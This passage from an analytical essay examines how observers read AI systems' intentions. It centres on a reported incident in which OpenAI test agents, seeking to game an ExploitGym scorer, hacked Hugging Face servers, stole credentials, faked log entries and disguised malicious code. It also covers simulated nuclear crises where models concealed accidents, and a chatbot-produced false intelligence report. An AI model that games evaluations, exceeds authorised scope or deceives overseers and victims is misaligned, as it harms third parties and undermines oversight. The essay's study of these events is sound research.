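Other details could have misled an investigator who judged the agents by human habits. The timing of the weekend intrusion depended on when OpenAI had restarted its tests and when the agents happened to make their discoveries, but an investigator could have thought the intruder was counting on a thin staff. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the most important coordinators. A defender could have taken the lull for a withdrawal, or for a sign that the intruder had found what it wanted. METR thinks some outside process probably shut the agents down, but doesn't know why.

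Hugging Face later reconstructed much more. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face matched its own logs to logs the agents had left on an outside sandbox they used. The recovered actions included submissions to an evaluation, which strongly suggested that somebody was testing the agents. By then OpenAI had come forward and was helping with the analysis, so we can't tell whether Hugging Face would have reached that conclusion on its own.

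### OpenAI's first account of the motive

OpenAI's tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a piece of software and a known weakness in it. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". It called these findings preliminary.

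Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, wrote for the German broadcaster DW that the models "went rogue", a phrase missing from OpenAI's written statement. "Rogue" suggests a system that has abandoned its task, while "hyperfocused" suggests one that pursues it too hard. Fortune (2026) reported that, three days after the announcement, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, including how the model had rationalized its behavior. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating.

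### METR's reading of the agents' reasons

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it acts. It also gave them the contents of an improvised message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

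The transcripts suggest that getting answers was not the agents' main goal. Within hours of setting up the board (four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the joint report), agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. Many agents could not use the intended weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved that way.

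The agents therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find this out from records of other test runs at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they had misjudged how the scorer worked.

To measure the motives, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label every reason each one gave.

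| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or other agents' records in a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

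Nearly all of the agents gave the first reason and nearly all gave the second, so the counts alone hardly separate the two. The AI reader also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30.

METR's conclusion is appropriately cautious. It says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. If the 100 agents had been a random sample, chance alone would put a margin of about 10 points on the figure of 60:

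$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

Labeling mistakes are a bigger worry. If 15 of the 60 agents really belonged with the 30, the two motives would be tied. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' records to study the scorer. The 100 agents were also not a random sample. They joined during one hour, and the agents that started the search for a way in may have had other reasons. The first of them was trying to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks.

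GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did the labeling. It also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The argument from the flags is stronger than the counts because it doesn't depend on the labels. An agent that can calculate its flag has little reason to steal it. A worked solution that used the intended weakness would still have been valuable, but many of the agents were already confident that none existed for their task.

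### What the agents wrote and what Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions but not their chains of thought, and when it disclosed the intrusion it did not know that the agents were taking a test. The METR and Redwood team had the agents' reasoning, the instructions OpenAI had given, and the messages between agents, and it could question nine OpenAI researchers. It also spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI on the analysis.

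The reasoning was useful partly because the agents did not seem to be writing it for an audience. They put great effort into faking the record of their actions, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain a faked entry, usually a small test. But METR found no agent that tried to fool the scorer by manipulating its chain of thought. The reasoning is therefore close to an index in Jervis's sense, though it can still leave out part of what produces a model's behavior.

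In the cases METR saw, the agents faked entries to deceive the automated scorer. Someone who found those entries without the agents' reasoning would probably conclude that the agents were hiding from investigators. The agents did sometimes mislead Hugging Face, for example by describing malicious changes to its code as temporary diagnostics. Hugging Face could reasonably treat such a label as evidence of hostile intent, since a human intruder would also use a deceptive label.

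METR had limited access. OpenAI controlled the data, set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The researchers could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. Their datasets included a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

### An attack that nobody ordered

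OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do so it could design safeguards. It told each agent to attack one piece of software through one weakness. The agents had learned to keep looking for a way to pass, even when the task was impossible and the search led to someone else's servers.

Unlike the controller in the invented patrol boat example, which kept to its rule and had a "purpose" only in a loose sense, these agents had goals they could state, and many knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did, although one refused to take part.

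The agents also did not all have the same goal. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be hosting the software it had to attack, and lost interest when other agents found no connection. A quarter of the 100 sampled agents cited an assignment from another agent. The campaign had a main purpose only in the sense that most participants seem to have shared one, and there was no single mind behind it for an outsider to find.

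It is less clear why the models behaved this way, because METR agreed not to investigate how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI reports that it trained its internal model's agents while they had an unintended message board and internet access, so they may have learned to look for both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

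The damage did not depend on any of this. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to change their access tokens. It would have needed to take the same steps against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. RAND's players had called steps of this kind no-regret options.

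By RAND's definition, the attack resembles accidental escalation, since nobody ordered it. But OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Knowing who was acting and what the agents' orders were seems to have reassured them too much, since they could infer little from the orders about what the agents would do next. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

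### Language-model agents and a corporate target

The agents were language models, which learn from human writing before further training, and none of the investigations describes them as products of self-play. Hugging Face could see at once that somebody was stealing credentials and moving through its systems, as it would have with a human hacker. Investigators had to explain who was behind a familiar kind of attack and what it was for, but no single action was as puzzling as move 37. A controller trained by self-play on a simulator would also leave no English account of its reasons, so METR's method would not work on it.

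Hugging Face was also a company, with no adversary whose aims it had studied for years and no forces to retaliate with. OpenAI came to it voluntarily, and in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. A state that found a rival's agents in its military networks would be much more suspicious from the start, and the rival might deny everything or not know the truth itself. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were a week after shutting them out, and it did not have to decide during that week whether to strike back.

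## When the interpreter is also an AI

AI models did much of the work of investigating the July intrusion. Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the attack from its logs, and GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the attackers' motives for METR. A crisis manager could likewise ask an AI what a rival's maneuver is for. The AI could compare the maneuver with far more recorded behavior than any officer remembers, and answer within seconds. But it may have learned the wrong lessons from those records, and the people it advises may trust a bad answer or ignore a good one.

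### Language models forecasting each other

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had language models try to read one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

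On every turn, a model assessed the situation and the rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next action, naming one option and how confident it was. It then signaled the action it claimed it would take and separately chose the action it really took. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn, so a forecast depended on the rival's record. The models could see the signals and actions of the last five turns, plus any earlier occasion when the rival had gone far beyond its signal with a nuclear move.

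The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000, which he used to score the forecasts. The models received only descriptions in words, not the numbers.

| Forecaster | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Usual tendency | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 points | Almost none | 6% |
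| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 points | Expected rivals to be milder than they were | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 points | Expected rivals to be harsher than they were | 8% |

The share of forecasts within 50 points is less impressive than it looks, because most of the conventional military actions are only 10 points apart. A model that forecast small border incursions (50) was within 50 points whether the rival sent its forces home (0) or launched an all-out conventional war (100). But between a nuclear test (250) and a final nuclear warning (950), a forecast had to name the exact action to be that close. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, so the scores can't show how much the models understood about their rivals beyond the rival's last move.

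### A record of restraint

Nine of the games had no deadline, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those it played against the other models. It usually held back, and its rivals learned to expect that. In games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six of eight.

Its rivals' worst forecasts came in those games. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won.

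In another game, Gemini expected an all-out conventional effort on turn 19 because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725), and the simulation's accident rule then turned this into strategic nuclear war (1,000). Gemini's forecast was 900 points too low. The accident accounts for 275 points of that error and Gemini's misreading for the other 625. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, but his main text explains that accidents produced it both times GPT-5.2 reached that level.)

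Gemini's forecast was reasonable given what it had seen. But nearly all of GPT-5.2's restraint came from turns when it still had time to recover, and Gemini needed to know what GPT-5.2 would do when time was running out. Payne suspects that training to please human raters had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat was certain, though he says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories, because the scenarios with deadlines told different stories from those without.

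Each forecast had to name a single action, so a model could not include a smaller chance of something much worse, even if it had written about that possibility. Before GPT-5.2's other strategic attack, Gemini wrote that its rival's habit of "crying wolf" might mask preparations for a real strike, yet it forecast only a threat. A crisis manager would need to know about the chance of a strike even if a milder action was more likely.

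The models also misjudged rivals that were not under a deadline. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time between 200 and 500 points. Payne says the other models failed to adapt even though the pattern was in the records they saw each turn. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's "poor self-calibration", but Payne considers it deliberate.

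### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne's accident rule applied whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125). With a probability of 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, the simulation moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

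The models could have used public statements to tell their rivals about accidents, but none did. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Claude expected a rival to mistake one of its accidents for part of a calculated strategy, which would provide cover for its next deliberate step. The game rewarded this silence because one side could gain territory only by taking it from the other.

Payne says that rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, but he gives examples and no rate. His totals do allow a rough estimate of how often a rival should have suspected an accident. Every accident raised an action by at least 50 points, and he counts an action as going beyond its signal when it is at least 50 points higher. Multiplying each model's rate of such excesses by its approximate number of turns gives

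$$0.178\times190 + 0.242\times180 + 0.099\times280 \approx 105, \qquad \frac{46}{105}\approx 0.44$$

So as many as four in ten of the excesses may have been accidents. The true share is lower if some accidents happened to models that had chosen less than they signaled. Still, a rival that assumed every excess was intentional could often have been wrong. Some of what Payne counts as deception also seems to result from his own accident rule, because his figures compare the signal with the action after the accident.

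But one of his two examples of misreading is weak. After an accident by Claude, Gemini said that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, four accidents in five turns would happen only about twice in a thousand. Gemini was probably right that most of the excesses were deliberate, even if it missed the one accident.

### Calmer games with looser rules

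Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected something similar from their AI players but at first did not see it. In their first version, the two states set their own goals, and the crisis ended without war but with nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one state, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again ended the crisis without war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

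League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, while Payne attributes much of it to the models. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text, which contains much about coercion and nuclear deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the objectives and the format of the moves, which players wrote themselves instead of choosing from a menu. They concede that they can't tell which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the objectives and the format separately.

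Payne's rules partly support their explanation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so his game rewarded escalation much as AlphaDogfight's scoring rewarded head-on attacks. But the rules can't be the whole cause, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling.

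For someone trying to read an AI, the dispute matters less than the size of the change in League and Dawson's third version. An observer who had studied the first two versions would have expected restraint in the third, and would have been wrong because of a single instruction they couldn't see.

League and Dawson also found that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the current game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board. If a model advising a crisis manager did this, it might explain an unfamiliar maneuver by its resemblance to a famous one.

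### Officers who take advice from an AI

A person would probably still decide what to do with an AI's interpretation. Researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. According to Defense One (2026), one team wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust faulty output from a decision-support system.

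The team ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. Participants identified a target on their own, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, meaning it was closer to what the advice deserved. This is encouraging, but a survey can't reproduce the pressures of battle, and cadets are not the senior officers who would advise a government in a crisis.

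Another experiment suggests that people trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting decisions. In *AI for Military Support*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an abstract that very probably belongs to the same study. It reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

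If the same holds for reading an adversary, officials might disregard an AI most when the stakes are highest. That would help when the AI was wrong but do harm when it had correctly recognized a maneuver as harmless. Explanations might help, but describing a learned policy in ordinary words can mislead, as the disagreement over the purpose of move 37 suggests.

In both experiments, people knew that the advice came from a machine. In 2026, US commanders nearly acted on a conclusion without knowing that it came from an AI.

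### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air.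 Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake.

CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The account of the main events is plausible and fairly detailed, but no official has confirmed it in these articles, and the remark about a war is one person's judgment.

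The ship had done nothing strange, and the mistake was entirely the interpreter's. The second use of AI made the mistake harder to see by making a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary report. If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials would have had to work out why armed Americans had seized a merchant ship on an ordinary voyage, and a chatbot's mistake would probably not have been among the first explanations they considered.

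People prevented the boarding by looking more closely, which supports keeping them in the process. But they caught the error late, and nobody knows how often such checks fail. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military services have no common guidelines for catching them.

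### Learning the opponent's habits

An AI reader would be most useful for estimating how likely a maneuver is under each possible set of orders, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Its estimate would depend on whose behavior it had learned. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, rated move 37 as far less likely than KataGo's network, trained on self-play, does. A general-purpose chatbot learns largely from human writing, so it would probably find a ring of uncrewed boats about as strange as the patrol ship's captain did.

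A copy of the rival's controller would be the best teacher, but a rival is unlikely to hand one over. Recordings of past encounters are easier to get, though they say little about rare behavior. If a controller has never made a certain maneuver in n encounters, its true rate p could still be as high as the value that makes such a run of luck only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

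After 30 shadowing missions without a head-on approach, the rate of such approaches could be anything up to about 10 percent. In the border example, the pilot who judged by human habits assumed a rate of 0.1 percent and concluded that the chance of harmless shadowing was 13 percent. A rate of 10 percent, which is also consistent with the recordings, would raise that chance to 94 percent.

Engineers could also build stand-ins for a rival's controller by training their own in simulators like the ones the rival probably uses. This should work for tactics that the scoring strongly rewards, since Heron and Lockheed separately arrived at head-on gun attacks. It would work less well for arbitrary habits, because the stand-in might learn a different convention from the rival's controller, as the two DORAs apparently did.

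Even a good model of the rival's habits can fail when the rival's situation or orders change, as Gemini's forecast did near the deadline. For the same reason, peacetime patrols are a poor guide to behavior in a crisis. The rival can also retrain its controller or deliberately mislead the AI interpreting it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that an adversary could corrupt such a system's training data or feed it false sensor readings during an operation.

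Asking the AI twice offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious maneuver in 100 is a real attack, and that the reader raises the alarm for 95 percent of attacks and 5 percent of harmless maneuvers. After one alarm, the chance of an attack is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 16\%$$

If a second reader also raises the alarm, the chance rises to about 78 percent when its errors are independent of the first reader's, but stays at 16 percent when it is a copy that makes the same mistakes. League and Dawson make this point about wargames, comparing repeated runs of one model to reweighing a steak while the butcher presses a thumb on the scale.

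The language of the question can matter too. League and Dawson cite a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models gave answers friendlier to the government of a country with strict press control when prompted in that country's language. The study didn't cover strategic decisions, but an analyst could ask about a Chinese maneuver in both Chinese and English to see whether the answer changed.

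A well-designed AI interpreter could also report the total that Bayes' rule divides out, which is the probability of the maneuver under the whole list of explanations. For the pilot in the border example who knew the controller, that total was about 20 percent. For the other pilot it was 0.7 percent, which was a reason not to rely on the calculated 69 percent chance of a gun attack. A chatbot's written answer doesn't normally include this figure. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not even know at first that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion.

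## What made a purpose readable, and what a crisis would lack

An AI interpreter needs much the same things that helped people in the earlier cases, above all a record of how the system behaves. The table below compares the conditions under which observers worked. Its last row describes a hypothetical crisis in which one state's self-play system maneuvers near another state's forces.

| Case | Goal known? | Rules fixed? | Past behavior visible? | Time to think? | Could anyone inspect the system? | First reading right? |
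|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes | Yes | A few games | Minutes | DeepMind | Mostly not |
| AlphaGo's errors in game 4 | Yes | Yes | A few games | Minutes | DeepMind | Observers unsure |
| Deep Blue's last move in game 1 | Yes | Yes | Little | Overnight | IBM | Disputed |
| Deep Blue's drawable position in game 2 | Yes | Yes | Little | Minutes | IBM | No |
| AlphaZero's sacrifices | Yes | Yes | Thousands of games | Years | DeepMind; outsiders had a similar program | Often for the style, less often for the move |
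| Libratus's large bets | Yes | Yes | Each day's hands | 20 days | Its designers | Unknowable for a single bet |
| DORA in Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Whole games, for the experts | Ample, for the experts | Its designers | Unclear |
| Heron's head-on gun attacks | Yes | Yes | Earlier fights | Seconds per pass | Heron | Yes |
| CSIS's exercises | No | No | An intelligence estimate | One round at a time | No | Divided, then right |
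| RAND's Los Angeles exercise | No | No | None | Two hours | No | Nobody scored the guesses |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | No | Logs of the intrusion | Days | OpenAI, later METR | Partly |
| Payne's simulated crises | In part | Yes | Last five turns | One turn at a time | Not the rival | 51 to 66 percent of forecasts were close |
| Maneuver in a real crisis | In part at best | No | Some patrols | Seconds to days | Only the owner | Unknown |

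The table can't show how often observers misread such systems, because these cases became well known for surprising people. AlphaGo also played hundreds of moves that nobody remarked on. The last column leaves out disagreements among observers. Fan Hui says he saw the point of move 37 within seconds, while other professionals reportedly laughed at it.

A known goal and fixed rules were not enough for a correct first reading. Everyone who watched the board games had both, and many were still wrong or unsure. Those who did better usually had experience of the particular system, Fan Hui from months of practice games and Banger from watching earlier dogfights. But the effect of that experience is hard to separate from other factors. The people who studied AlphaZero had years as well as thousands of games, and the purpose of a head-on gun attack is obvious to a fighter pilot who has seen it once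 or twice.

AlphaGo's goal was also always to beat Lee Sedol, so observers had to work out only how a move would help it win, not whether it was hostile. A crisis manager first has to work out whether the rival wants a fight at all. Hugging Face's investigators knew that somebody had broken in, but not what the intruder wanted.

In every game somebody could inspect the system, but that person usually worked for the side that had built it. One of DeepMind's programmers checked AlphaGo's files and shared what was there by the next day, when the company had little to lose by sharing it. Kasparov's side received a log for Deep Blue's bishop move but considered it inadequate. If a navy's AI controller had just surrounded a foreign warship, the navy would have better reasons than IBM had to keep its files closed.

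### What one likelihood can change

Invented numbers show how much experience of a system could matter. Suppose that the captain of the patrol ship, before the uncrewed boats form their ring, gives a 10 percent chance to an attack, 10 percent to a malfunction and 80 percent to a limited purpose such as shadowing. Judging by human captains, he or she expects a ring in 5 percent of attacks, 2 percent of malfunctions and 0.1 percent of limited missions. Bayes' rule then gives

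$$P(\text{limited purpose}\mid\text{ring}) = \frac{0.8\times0.001}{0.1\times0.05+0.1\times0.02+0.8\times0.001} = \frac{0.0008}{0.0078}\approx 10\%$$

If a captain knows from earlier encounters that this controller forms a ring in 3 percent of its limited missions, only the probability of a ring given a limited mission changes, from 0.001 to 0.03. The third row of the table keeps that value but uses prior chances of 40, 10 and 50 percent to reflect the suspicion present in a crisis.

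| Captain | Attack | Malfunction | Limited purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by human habits | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| Knows the controller | 16% | 6% | 77% |
| Knows the controller but distrusts the rival | 54% | 5% | 41% |

The captain can avoid the worst mistake without knowing the controller well. A limited purpose becomes as likely as an attack once the captain thinks that rings occur in one in 160 limited missions. But a captain who knows the controller well may still suspect the state behind it. In the third row an attack is again the most likely explanation, and the captain may be right to think so, because states attack more often in crises than in quiet times.

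A better reading may also not change what the captain does. Suppose that waiting through a real attack would cost c times as much as firing on boats that meant no harm. If p is the chance of an attack, firing is the less costly choice when

$$p\,c > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At 64 percent, firing is better if c is above 0.56, and at 16 percent, it is better only if c is above 5.2. A captain with 200 people on board could easily think that losing the ship would be more than five times as bad as sinking uncrewed boats. A crisis manager in the capital also has to count the war that sinking the boats might start, which lowers c.

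### Able Archer 83

People also misread each other, so it would be unfair to expect perfect understanding from AI systems. The standard example is Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise in November 1983. Officers rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war, went through the alert levels up to the highest, and practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, but NATO had no plan to attack.

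Since 1981, Soviet intelligence services had been under orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness.

Analysts and historians still disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought that judgment too complacent. Its report, released in 2015, warned that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Nate Jones takes the danger seriously in *Able Archer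 83* (2016), while Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet-bloc states, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

Moscow had advantages that the patrol ship's captain lacks. It had watched NATO exercises for decades, and it had days to think and agents inside the alliance. One of them, Rainer Rupp, who worked for East Germany at NATO headquarters, has said he reported no preparations for a real attack. These advantages were enough if Miles is right, but if the board was right, they were barely enough or luck helped.

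Able Archer was also puzzling because it fitted two explanations equally well. A rehearsal for nuclear war is meant to look like the real thing, so a Soviet analyst would have expected much the same radio traffic in either case. The traffic could therefore do little to change what the analyst already believed about NATO. The ring of boats poses a different problem, because it resembles nothing in human practice. A self-play system used in an exercise could present both problems at once.

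Rupp's case also suggests that a spy in the rival's headquarters could learn the state's aim and the operators' orders without learning what a trained controller would do. He could truthfully report that nobody had ordered an attack and still be as surprised by the ring as anyone, unless he also had the controller or the records of its training.

Two months before Able Archer, the Soviet early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. But he was judging his own side's machine, which he had reason to know, and did not have to guess the purpose of an American one.

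### How far the games carry over to war

Scharre thinks one of AI's main military attractions is that it behaves unlike humans. Besides Go, chess, poker and the dogfights, he cites StarCraft II and Dota 2, computer games where each side commands units in real time and sees only part of what the other is doing. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents attacked almost without pause, even when their reactions were slowed to human speed. They also judged very precisely when a badly damaged character could still risk a fight, a situation in which human players are often cautious.

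Scharre thinks AI agents switch between caution and risk more readily than people do, depending on the position, though he doesn't conclude that they are more aggressive. This helps them in a game but makes their intentions harder to read, because an AI controller that has kept its distance for months may close in as soon as the position favors it, without any change in its orders. He also notes that AlphaZero and AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, moved pieces or units elsewhere once an attack no longer needed them. At sea, such a move could look like restraint.

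Scharre also describes the agents' weaknesses. When an audience picked a poor team of characters for the Dota 2 agents, the agents kept to their usual tactics, which didn't suit that team. Whenever the game's developer changed the game, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the model. So a strange maneuver in combat might come from a system that is handling a new situation badly. Scharre writes mainly about how to win fights, but he says alien habits may be a disadvantage where AI systems have to cooperate with people. A crisis is partly such a case, since both sides need to cooperate enough to avoid a war.

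In *The Age of AI* (2021), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher use the same games to reason about grand strategy. One of their opening examples is AlphaZero, which gave up pieces that human players considered vital. They describe it as having a logic of its own and no strategy in the human sense. Deterrence depends on each side's estimate of what the other can and will do, and they ask what happens to it if commanders rely on systems they can't fully follow themselves.

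Later work on AlphaZero weakens the analogy somewhat. Grandmasters recognized much of its style, and researchers found many familiar concepts in its network, but they needed the program or thousands of its games. A state could study its own controllers in the same way and come to understand them, while its rival still could not. The worry about unreadable strategies is therefore better founded for the rival than for the state's own commanders. AlphaZero also trained on the exact rules of chess, and nobody has shown that a military simulator would produce strategies as sound.

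James Johnson worries that an AI built around fixed goals may miss a rival's attempts to calm a crisis. His concern seems justified for a controller trained in a simulator with no peaceful outcomes, since nothing in its training would reward responding to such attempts. The evidence is less clear for language models. The models in Payne's games tracked whether a rival's signals matched its actions, but they often drew the wrong conclusion.

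In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes the main case for expecting restraint. He argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and that militaries want weapons that work. A state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack therefore has little reason to accept the risks of automating its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing those forces has more reason, and he names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted. He adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may also accept more risk.

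Horowitz expects people to overestimate AI at first, then trust it too little as it improves, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. His argument is also mostly about nuclear weapons, and he grants that fast conventional warfare could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if governments automate nothing nuclear. A navy with secure missile submarines might still send out boats that learned by self-play. But its leaders could wait with less risk when a rival's boats did something odd, because waiting would not endanger the whole deterrent, and so secure forces lower c in the captain's calculation.

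Scharre's and Horowitz's arguments conflict mainly over what commanders will want. A commander who expects strange tactics to win will put up with some unpredictability, while one who fears losing control will not. The same military could hold both attitudes if it were cautious about missiles and enthusiastic about drones.

### Incident agreements and hotlines

Governments can try to supply some of what the table's last row lacks. Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, such as notification, inspection and rules for military encounters, to make an unwanted war less likely. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it placed similar restrictions on pilots. The two navies met regularly to discuss incidents.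 Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

An agreement like this brings encounters at sea closer to having fixed rules. A rule against simulated attacks would also apply to the uncrewed jet in the border example, which keeps its nose pointed at the other aircraft's cockpit. Engineers could penalize this aiming in training, as Lockheed's team penalized its agent for flying too low.

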